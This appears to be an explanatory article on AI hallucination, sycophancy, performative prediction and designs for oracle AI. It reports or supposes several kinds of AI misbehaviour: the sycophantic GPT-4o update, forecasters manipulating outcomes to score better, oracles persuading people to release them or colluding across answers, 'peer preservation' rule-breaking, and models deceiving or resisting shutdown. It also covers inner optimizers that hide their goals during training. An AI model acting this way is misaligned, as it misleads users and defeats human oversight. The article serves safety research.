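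The theory also assumes that the training text is true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework it builds on has no notion of truth beyond the text itself. Under that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. A popular myth repeated on thousands of pages would count as a fact. Bengio and colleagues want to record most sources as claims that somebody made, and reserve plain factual statements for measurements, proofs and hypotheses under examination. They specify what this conversion must achieve but have not supplied a finished method.

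None of this makes hallucination inevitable for a finished chatbot. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions they cover, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. It would have a large δ, because real text doesn't consist mostly of admissions of ignorance. That makes it "poorly calibrated" in the theorem's sense, which concerns how closely a model's output resembles its training text. Its stated confidence could still match how often it is right, which is the usual meaning of calibration and the one that matters to a reader.

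### How grading rewards guessing

Developers can use post-training to teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's own tests work against this. Most benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore does best by always guessing, since even an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero.

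In a review of ten popular benchmarks, nine gave no credit for abstention (declining to answer). The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit, but its grading guide suggests that "I don't know" may score below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answers almost everything and gets over three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. However, o4-mini still has slightly higher accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly.

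A benchmark can influence a model without serving as its training reward, because developers use scores to choose data, methods and the version they release. This is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much guessing it causes. Vempala, a co-author, described the 2025 work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, which fits the argument but doesn't show whether the grading of abstention was responsible.

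### A penalty for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to make wrong answers cost something and to say so in the question. The examiner chooses a confidence target t and tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs

t / (1 − t).

A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect to score

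p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t.

With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, and the 2026 version corrects it.) If a model is 60% confident in its answer, its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer.

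| Confidence target | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% belief | Expected score at 80% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Proper scoring rules reward a forecaster for reporting probabilities honestly, whereas this rule only has to get the model to decide correctly whether to answer. Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add to this idea by stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust to it, and by proposing to build the penalty into the benchmarks that developers already compete on instead of creating another hallucination test.

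The right target depends on how much harm an error would do. As Kalai and colleagues note, inventing the meaning of an acronym is less harmful than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so a chatbot that does well on these tests may still misjudge the stakes in ordinary use. The three-way grading also has no category for useful hedges, such as "sometime in autumn", which would have been a good answer to the birthday question.

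### Measured errors and the cost of abstaining

In the 2026 paper's experiment, four models released in 2025 were tested on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA under two conditions. In the first, each model answered each question directly. In the second, it wrote two independent answers and judged whether they agreed, then gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. The table shows the results. Its wrong and unanswered shares are calculated from the scores that Kalai and colleagues report, so they may be off by about a point.

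| Model | Correct / wrong / no answer | With the consistency check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

The check cut GPT-5's errors by about two thirds. When the model did answer, it was right 75% of the time instead of 53%. However, the check also lost 7 correct answers per 100 questions and required extra computation to write a second answer and compare the two. Gemini 3 Pro lost the most correct answers for each error avoided, 10 for every 19 wrong answers prevented. Even for Gemini, the check is worthwhile if a wrong answer does slightly more than half as much harm as a right answer does good. Under ordinary accuracy, a wrong answer scores the same as no answer, so all four models scored lower with the check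 than without it.

Telling the models about the penalty also helped. Without the consistency check, Grok 4's average score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18 when the penalty was 1 point. But when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero unless they used the check. They were still far too confident, since they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

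SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts, such as the years in which a particular nineteenth-century Mexican general was vice president, so its error rates are probably much higher than those for everyday questions. In June and July 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a large audit with the BBC using news questions, which are closer to ordinary use. The audit involved 22 organisations in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. Journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025).

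The EBU and BBC found that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and about a fifth of answers had major accuracy problems, including invented or outdated information. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with under 25% for every other assistant. ASIS International reports that the share of answers to questions about BBC news with significant issues fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37%.

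The 45% figure is therefore not a rate of falsehood, since a true answer could still cite the wrong article. The evaluators also worked for broadcasters that compete with the assistants for audiences. Abstaining more often would not fix everything the journalists objected to. A companion guide from the EBU and BBC lists refusing legitimate news questions as a separate failure, alongside an over-confident tone.

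Web search also reduces hallucination by giving the model text to consult. It doesn't remove the incentive to guess when the search finds nothing useful, and it does little to prevent mistakes such as miscounting letters.

### How approval teaches flattery

The incentive to flatter comes from another part of post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains its chatbots after pretraining. The model first learns from examples of ideal answers. In reinforcement learning, it then writes answers to a prompt, which are scored with several reward signals, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

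People can like an answer because it is good or because it agrees with them, and a thumbs-up looks the same in both cases. If agreement raises ratings even slightly, training on those ratings makes the model more agreeable without anyone asking for it.

How far this goes depends on how the signals are weighted. Suppose the main reward signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while user feedback gives them 0.6 and 0.9. If feedback has 30% of the weight, the candid answer scores 0.88 and the flattering one 0.83. If feedback has 50%, the candid answer scores 0.80 and the flattering one 0.85. A moderate change in weights can therefore reverse which answer training favours, even when the ratings themselves stay the same.

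OpenAI describes something similar in its account of an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which it rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the chatbot's memory of its users, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

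The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had tested the update beforehand. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured the same kind of approval that had helped to cause it.

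OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report an experiment that isolates the new signal. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company more broadly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Afterwards it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. It gave no figures for how much flattery the update had added or the rollback had removed.

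### What flattery does to users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured sycophancy in 11 leading models by how often they endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. Across 11,587 prompts, the models did so 49% more often than humans. The researchers then tested how sycophancy affects people.

Two thousand of the prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts whose writers the community had judged to be at fault. The models took the writer's side in 51% of them. In one example from the study, reported by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the person's intention to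 clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested the consequences. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be at fault, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour over eight turns.

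Flattering replies made participants surer that they were in the right, by 2.0 and 1.5 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined conflicts and by 1.0 point in the real ones. They were also 28%, 21% and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends than people who got critical replies. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, about 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

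The smaller effects in live conversations are the better guide to ordinary use, but they also need careful interpretation. The study had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but participants tended to read them as approval. In the live chats, each participant brought a different conflict and no outside judge established who had been at fault, so some of the people who became more willing to apologise may have done nothing wrong.

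Making a flattering reply sound machine-like rather than warm did little to change its effect. People trusted a reply less when they were told an AI had written it than when they thought a human had, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much. Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair".

The experiments also indicate that candour would make a chatbot less popular. Participants rated flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the live chats they were 13% more likely to say they would return to the flattering chatbot. The candid chatbot shows that developers can build a less flattering model without new technology, but they would have to accept lower ratings and possibly fewer returning users. When a system abstains, people lose correct answers they could have used, whereas with a candid chatbot they mostly lose reassurance. Some of that reassurance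 will have been deserved, so replacing constant praise with constant criticism would not make a chatbot more reliable.

### Wrong answers and dishonest answers

An answer is wrong if it conflicts with the facts, and dishonest if it conflicts with what the model itself treats as true or likely. Ordinary accuracy tests can't separate the two because they compare answers only with the facts.

To tell inaccurate answers from dishonest ones, a tester needs at least two answers to the same question. The first comes from a neutral prompt, repeated several times to see whether the answer is stable. For the second, the tester adds pressure that is irrelevant to the truth, such as a user who insists on a particular answer. The tester measures accuracy by comparing the neutral answer with the truth, and honesty by comparing the two answers. The EBU and BBC similarly classify sycophancy in their guide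 as inappropriate sensitivity to the wording of a prompt.

Take the question of France's capital, asked neutrally and then by a user who insists that it is Nice:

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, every time | Paris | Accurate and honest |
| Paris, every time | Nice | Accurate when asked neutrally, but sycophantic |
| Lyon, every time | Lyon | Wrong but honest |
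| A different city each time | Any city | A guess, with no stable belief to misreport |

The test can also expose dishonesty that produces correct answers. If a model consistently says "Lyon" but switches to "Paris" as soon as a user insists on it, an accuracy test counts "Paris" as correct. The tester has to choose questions where the user's opinion carries no information, because a model that defers to a user about the user's own street may simply be using good evidence.

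The three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave belong in the last row of the table. The model was told to answer only if it knew, but it presented a guess as knowledge and so misrepresented its confidence. It did not lie about the date itself, because it was not hiding the right one. Testers can detect this kind of bluffing by checking the model's calibration, or by raising the penalty for errors and seeing whether it abstains more often.

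Personal advice is harder to test because there is often no agreed truth. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies that he did what was right for him, the reply both contradicts and flatters him. Cheng and colleagues used a crowd's verdict as their standard, which brings in the crowd's biases. A tester could avoid this by describing the same quarrel twice, once from each side. If the model answers that each side was entirely in the right, at least one answer is flattery.

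All these comparisons rely on the neutral answer being the model's real view. If training has distorted that answer too, perhaps because raters share a misconception, the model will give the same distorted answer with or without pressure and pass the test.

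## Answers that change what they predict

Paris is the capital of France whatever a chatbot answers, so a tester can check the answer against a fixed fact. Many forecasts are harder to check because they can affect what happens. If a traffic service predicts a jam on the motorway, drivers may take other roads and the jam may never form. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction, a term that Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced in 2020 for predictions that change the outcome they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that the word "performative" comes from "performative utterance" in the philosophy of language. The usual example is a promise, which a speaker makes by saying it.

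*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) argues that predictions about people always affect what they predict. If a lender's model gives a borrower a high chance of default, the lender may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. The prediction then helps to make itself true, unlike the traffic forecast, which defeats itself. Other borrowers may rearrange their finances to get a better score, and the model then stops working.

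A trial on a small group may not reveal the problem. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a worst case in which an app's existing users behave as the app predicted and the wider population does the opposite. The developers would see excellent results among existing users just before the model failed on the wider population.

### Several forecasts can be correct

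A bank run is a good example because fear of a run is one of its causes. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability p of a run on a certain bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. In the example, the actual probability after publication is

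f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A fixed point is a forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it, so that f(p) = p. This bank has three, at 10%, 60% and 90%. Its finances are the same in all three cases, and only the published number differs. A forecast of 30% is not a fixed point, because publishing it reassures readers and lowers the actual chance to about 25%.

Suppose the newspaper notices such errors and keeps updating its forecast to the latest actual probability. Its forecasts will drift towards 10% if the first one is below 60%, and towards 90% if it is above. Even if the newspaper honestly corrects every mistake, its first guess could determine whether the bank ends up fairly safe or likely to collapse.

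There can also be a range of fixed points. Bengio and colleagues construct a case in which a number moves up or down at each step, and publishing any forecast from 25% to 75% that it will go up makes that forecast correct. A forecaster who always published 75% would push the number up, and one who always published 25% would push it down. Both would be perfectly calibrated, so a calibration test could not show that either was steering the number.

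Sometimes no forecast can be correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials order social distancing if the forecast chance of an outbreak exceeds 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always happens. Any forecast above 50% therefore makes the true chance zero, and any other forecast makes it 100%. The sudden switch at 50% rules out a correct forecast. If the true chance changed continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast would match the chance it produced.

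### How accuracy rewards influence

Proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. If publishing a forecast q changes the true probability to f(q), the expected squared-error penalty becomes

f(q)(1 − f(q)) + (q − f(q))².

The first term, the penalty for uncertainty, is no longer out of the forecaster's hands. A report that makes the event almost certain or almost impossible reduces it. The results for the bank are:

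| Published chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected squared-error penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 30% | 24.6% | 0.188 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The lowest penalty goes to a forecaster who announces that a run is certain. That forecast is slightly false and terrible for the bank. Restricting the forecaster to fixed points doesn't solve the problem, because 10% and 90% receive the same penalty, so the score doesn't favor the forecast under which the bank will probably survive. The logarithmic score doesn't help either, since the report that scores best under it on this curve is about 97%.

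Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule. For any such rule, they can construct a situation with a single fixed point where another forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. With the squared-error formula, a small departure from a fixed point adds a penalty proportional to the square of the misreport. The gain from a more predictable outcome is proportional to the misreport itself, so some exaggeration nearly always improves the score.

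They also simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes each. On average, the best-scoring forecast missed the true probabilities by a distance of 0.10, about the same as overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven. These were invented worlds with simple linear reactions, so the figure is only a rough guide to how large such errors could be.

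A trained system won't necessarily manipulate people just because manipulation would improve its score. A model that learns from a fixed archive of past events can't change those events. But *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways the incentive could still take effect. A system might search through possible answers and compare their expected scores, taking into account how each answer would affect readers. Developers or markets might keep the models with the best live results. A model trained only on past events might also start to influence events once it is deployed where it can.

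### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed removing the system's incentive to influence outcomes through its answers by rewarding it for accuracy only when nobody reads the answer. They illustrate the problem with forecasts of company profits. In their example, once investors and customers have read a forecast, the company's profit is 0.7 times what it would have been without it, plus 0.6 times the forecast.

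Suppose a company would have made a profit of 6 if nobody had published a forecast. A forecast of 6 raises its profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. If the oracle corrects its forecast to 7.8, the profit rises to 8.88. The forecast matches the profit only at 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. This forecast is perfectly accurate, but it is 75% higher than the profit the company would have made without it.

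Their solution, the counterfactual oracle, predicts the original 6. It works as follows:

1. A person asks about a measurable quantity F, such as next quarter's profit, and the oracle writes an answer o.
2. A random draw decides whether this will be an "erasure", which has a small probability.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
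4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic judge stores it, waits for the real value of F and rewards the oracle with a proper scoring rule S.

The reward is therefore

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. When people read the answer, the oracle has nothing to gain by influencing them, because its reward is zero whatever they do. In an erasure, it has no readers to influence. The answer with the highest expected reward is thus the best estimate of F in a world where nobody sees the answer.

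Armstrong and O'Rourke designed this for the most dangerous oracle they could imagine. They assume that it has unlimited intelligence, that it would get the largest possible reward by escaping, and that at least one answer would persuade people to release it. An ordinary oracle would give that answer. The counterfactual oracle gets no reward for escaping after shutdown. The argument holds only if the oracle cares about nothing but this reward and the judge can't be manipulated.

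They tested the scheme with 26 fictional companies whose undisturbed profits ranged from 25 down to 0. The oracle was a very small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, trained only on erasures. Its error on unread answers fell to zero, as intended, but its error on answers that people read did not, because it was predicting the profits companies would make if no one saw a forecast. The formula implies that a fully trained oracle would understate each company's actual profit by about 23%, as with the company that made 7.8 after a forecast of 6.

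Removing the incentive to manipulate introduces that error. It matters most to someone who needs to know what will actually happen, such as an investor. A health official may find a forecast that assumes nobody will read it more useful than an accurate one, because the official wants to know how bad an outbreak would be if nobody responded to the warning.

Training is also slow. If 1% of questions end in erasure, the oracle needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers, and each time an answer is scored, the person who asked goes without it. The judge may have to wait months for the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke let the oracle answer several questions in the same erasure and add up the scores, which speeds up learning but doesn't shorten the wait.

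People who lose an answer may be tempted to ask another oracle, but this would undermine the design. The first oracle might anticipate this and predict what happens when people read the second oracle's answer. Its forecast would then depend on an oracle's influence again. An organisation using this scheme has to accept that some questions will go unanswered, however urgent they are.

The greatest restriction is on what people can ask, because the judge needs a clearly specified result that it can measure without human help. A question about whether a medical treatment works gets a useful answer only if doctors actually test the treatment whenever there is an erasure. Questions about whether a law is fair or an essay is persuasive have no such result.

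### Limiting the answer to a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but makes the oracle choose from a list of answers its designers consider safe. The shortest useful list is "yes" and "no", and neither word seems likely to persuade anyone to release a dangerous machine.

This design can handle questions that no automatic judge could score. For example, a funder who wants to know which of several research projects is most promising could pay for the oracle's choice and for another project picked at random. The funder then rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out, which the funder can judge personally.

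The oracle can still make its answers come true, because people read them. Suppose it has to name the share that will rise most in a week. Without any announcement, share A would rise by 8% and share B by 6%, and being named adds five percentage points. Whichever of the two the oracle names will then rise most, A by 13% or B by 11%. Both answers earn the full reward, so the reward doesn't favour naming A, the share that would have risen most without an announcement. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions where announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best.

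The reward for each answer must also be final before the next question. If an oracle's reward depended on its results over 20 questions, it could sacrifice some accuracy early on to build a dangerous message out of individually harmless answers. With a separate reward for each question, it gains nothing from using one answer to set up a later one.

Using several oracles can bring the same danger back. Suppose the designers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, which allows 32 possible messages. They want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits, so they get 5 bits from each of two oracles. They have checked each oracle's 32 messages but not the 1,024 pairs, and two messages that are safe separately may be dangerous together.

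If the designers can verify the first half of the answer by itself, they can reward and shut down the first oracle before starting the second. If they can't, they can't decide either reward until people have read the whole answer. Each oracle could then supply half of a message that gets them both released, and both would gain from it.

All of this relies on the designers knowing how long a message must be to be dangerous, and Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest only that the designers estimate that length. A cautious estimate would keep answers too short to explain much, because nobody could check every possible text of even a few hundred words in advance.

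### Changing the score

Later researchers tried to keep full-length forecasts and improve the incentives. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that for a question with two outcomes, a suitable scoring rule can bring the best forecast as close to a fixed point as the designer likes, provided the forecast's effect on the outcome has a known limit. However, the stakes under such a rule vary enormously with the probability. A human forecaster might have millions of dollars at stake when the probability is near two thirds and a few cents when it is near one half. An AI trained this way could become much worse at judging probabilities near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero.

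In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model of two-outcome forecasts with audits. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring a forecast by an unbiased estimate of how far it lies from the probabilities it brought about. For squared error, this keeps the penalty for misreporting, (q − f(q))², and drops the penalty for uncertainty, so a forecaster gains nothing from making the world more predictable. But estimating that squared gap without bias requires at least two independent outcomes under the same forecast, and a one-time event, such as a particular panic at a particular bank, provides only one.

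Another approach is to change how the system learns. Oesterheld and colleagues consider procedures that treat the current outcome probabilities as given, choose the best forecast for them, observe the new probabilities and repeat. These procedures can settle only on fixed points, and they don't favor the ones that score better. Prediction markets give a similar result if no single trader has much influence. The resulting forecasts are honest, but which one emerges can depend on the starting point, as it did for the newspaper and the bank.

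### Forecasting the result of each possible response

A forecaster can sometimes avoid this problem by making a separate forecast for each possible response. In the pandemic example, no single probability of an outbreak is correct, but the forecaster can correctly predict many cases without social distancing and few cases with it. Boeken and colleagues compare this to climate projections, which give future temperatures for several levels of pollution. The method works if the forecast influences the outcome only through the response it is conditional on. If a frightening forecast also makes people stay at home without an order, the forecast has to be conditional on that response too.

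Conditional forecasts create a new way to manipulate people, because people use them to choose what to do. Hudson illustrates this with an example from Othman and Sandholm's earlier work on decision markets. In one version, a manager chooses between two projects, the first with a 50% chance of success and the second with a 25% chance. The manager picks the project for which an adviser gives the better forecast, then scores the adviser's forecast for that project with the logarithmic rule.

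An honest adviser has an expected loss of 0.69. If the adviser falsely gives the first project a 20% chance, the manager picks the second, and the adviser's expected loss falls to 0.56 because an outcome with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance. The manager's chance of success falls from 50% to 25%. Nobody tries the first project, so the lie is never discovered and the adviser's forecast looks accurate on the record.

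Hudson's remedy is to use two or more predictors and pay each for being more accurate than the others. Predictor i's score on the chosen action is

score of i = s(i) − average of s over the other predictors,

where s is an ordinary proper score. The scores always add up to zero. If a predictor steers the manager to an easier project, everyone's accuracy improves equally and nobody gains.

Suppose both advisers give the first project a 20% chance. The manager takes the second project, and both advisers score zero because their losses are equal. Either adviser could do better by honestly forecasting 50%. Under Hudson's "optimistic" rule, the manager believes the most favourable forecast for each project, so that one forecast would get the first project chosen, and the honest adviser would beat the liar by 0.22. Exaggerating the weaker project's chance doesn't help either, because the manager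 would choose that project and the exaggerator would lose to an honest rival.

Hudson proved that under zero-sum scoring, in every equilibrium (where no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts), the predictors report honestly on the best option and the manager chooses it. Zero-sum scoring is the only kind of rule that achieves this without building in a preference for particular outcomes. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are very unlikely to arise by accident.

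The proof assumes that all the predictors know the same true probabilities, which is a strong assumption for a hard forecast. The incentive to be honest about options that the manager doesn't choose is also weak. The options have to be specific too. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about restaurants without mentioning dishes. An adviser could predict a disappointing lunch, push the professor towards a cheap dish and so make the prediction come true. Adding detail multiplies the options, but a person can repeatedly halve the list, so ten comparisons are enough to reduce 1,024 options to one.

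Hudson tested the method on small networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately let each model benefit during training from its effect on the decision. Models trained with an ordinary score became the most accurate about the actions that were chosen. But their accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the quality of the decisions stopped improving. Models trained with zero-sum scores kept improving on both measures.

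In another experiment, Hudson retrained models that had already learned to manipulate. Setting two different predictions from the same model against each other reduced the manipulation faster, and by more, than removing the incentive did. This is encouraging because developers may not notice the problem until after training. But these were neither language models nor models of real readers, and Hudson says the next step is to test in more complex environments with real data.

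### Publication as an action

The Scientist AI proposal instead separates the predictor's estimate from the decision to publish it. Bengio and colleagues treat publishing a prediction as an intervention, meaning something people do to the world, such as introducing a tax or giving a patient a drug. The predictor can then estimate the effects of publishing as it would the effects of a tax.

For the bank, ordinary program code would ask the predictor how likely a run is if the newspaper publishes 10%, then 20%, and so on. Bengio and colleagues call this code the scaffold. It looks for a number q that satisfies

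q = Q(run | the newspaper publishes q),

where Q is the predictor's estimate. This is the fixed-point condition again, but the predictor only answers the questions. The scaffold makes the choice among 10%, 60% and 90%, and it has to follow explicit rules that people can audit. One permitted rule is to prefer the fixed point with the lowest predicted chance of serious harm, which here would be 10%.

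The scaffold also compares publishing a forecast with publishing nothing. Suppose the predictor estimates an 8% chance of a run if the newspaper publishes nothing. Publishing 10% multiplies the odds of a run by about 1.3, while publishing 90% multiplies them by more than 100. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the scaffold withholds the forecast.

If there is no fixed point, Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to choose the forecast that comes closest to being one. In the pandemic example, this rule works badly by itself. Every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points, and the least wrong is a forecast of exactly 50%. Officials act only on forecasts above 50%, so they would do nothing and the outbreak would follow. The harm check would need to block this forecast, or the scaffold could give the officials the two conditional forecasts instead.

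Under consequence invariance, the training run that produces a predictor never rewards it for what happens after its predictions are published. Developers can add later observations to a future version's training data, but only as ordinary records of what happened. Consequence invariance removes the direct incentive in the bank example, where a forecaster could earn a better score by causing a bank run. Whether it is enough to keep a predictor from developing goals is a separate question.

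The predictor still has to know how people react to forecasts, including ones nobody has published before. To teach it, Bengio and colleagues suggest deliberately creating small opportunities for predictions to affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. But small experiments may be a poor guide to a national panic. Rodemann and colleagues also prove a trade-off between learning from the world and changing it with predictions. So far the Scientist AI scheme is a set of requirements and includes no test of how well a predictor could estimate its own influence.

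Letting the scaffold choose also means that its developers have to decide which outcomes are better. Almost everyone would prefer the bank to survive. But suppose a published election forecast affects who bothers to vote, and there are two fixed points with different winners. Either forecast would be accurate if published, and "least harm" is not a neutral rule for choosing between them. A company might prefer the more profitable one. Auditors could check which rule the scaffold follows, but inspecting its code would not settle who should win the election. *When Predictions Shape Reality* calls this ability to steer people "performative power", and *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* argues that performative systems place new responsibilities on developers, regulators and policy-makers.

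## Whether a pure predictor can acquire goals of its own

The scaffold in the bank example chose the safest forecast using the predictor's own estimates of harm. If the predictor favoured a bank run, it could overstate the danger of publishing 10% and understate the danger of publishing 90%. The scaffold would then publish the alarming 90% forecast while following its rules, and auditors who read its code would find nothing wrong. Bengio and colleagues call this problem "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified and that may not show in the system's answers.

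Consequence invariance removes one reason for a predictor to develop a preference about events, but a preference might also arise in other ways.

### Where an unintended goal could come from

One source of goals is imitation. People write about wanting to stay alive, win arguments and hide their mistakes, and a model that learns to continue such text may learn to act as if it had the same drives. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests this may explain "peer preservation", in which an AI system breaks safety rules to protect other AI systems. Breaking the rules is risky for the system and doesn't help with the user's task, but people take similar risks for their friends. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites a related finding by the AI company Anthropic that training models on text that mentions undesirable behaviour makes them more likely to behave that way.

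Rewarding approval could also create goals. Raters like agreeable answers, so chatbots already learn to flatter, which means choosing words for their effect on a person. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the same pressure could lead to deception or resistance to shutdown. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which current models did both. But developers had trained those models on both human text and rewards, so it's unclear from the behaviour alone which was responsible.

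A predictor could acquire goals even without human text or human raters, and this possibility is the hardest to rule out. Training searches through the possible settings of a neural network for one that predicts well. Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that this search might find a network that runs a search of its own. Such a network is often called an inner optimizer. For example, a network trained to predict a chess master's moves might do so by searching for good moves. An inner optimizer has an objective, which may differ from the one the developers intended.

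In the worst case, the inner optimizer has a goal about the outside world and can detect that it is in training. It predicts well during training because bad predictions would lead the training algorithm to alter it, so its training record would look just like an honest predictor's. After release, it starts choosing answers that serve its goal.

### The case against a scheming predictor

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter reject this argument and five others for the view that a model trained to imitate people would cause human extinction. They point out that Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that such deception might happen, and drew their examples from reinforcement learning. They argue that a model that gained total control over humanity would be a very poor imitation of a human, because no human has ever done so, and that training pushes models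 towards good imitation.

They also doubt that an inner optimizer would come to model itself as acting on the world. It exists only because it helps the network predict, so it needs to model how its choices affect the network's calculation, which ends when the network gives its answer. Modeling how its choices also change events on Earth would add complexity without improving any prediction. The network may contain a great deal of information about Earth, but it has never observed its own calculations changing anything there.

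Cohen and Hutter argue that even if a schemer did form, further training would probably remove it. To do well in training, a scheming network needs a part that works out the correct prediction. The scheming part's only role is then to approve that prediction, which is a trivial task. Each training step adjusts the network's parameters to improve prediction, so it would tend to turn the idle part into something more useful. The schemer couldn't prevent this, because it has to approve the correct predictions to keep doing well in training. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that this argument is not conclusive.

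They also distinguish working out a plan from carrying it out. A model that predicts how a manager would get computers manufactured may have to calculate which emails she would send, but nobody makes the computers unless something sends the emails.

These replies make a scheming predictor seem less likely, but they rest on judgements about which networks training tends to find, not on experiments. The point about human limits also applies only to systems built to imitate people, not to those built to answer questions that no person can answer.

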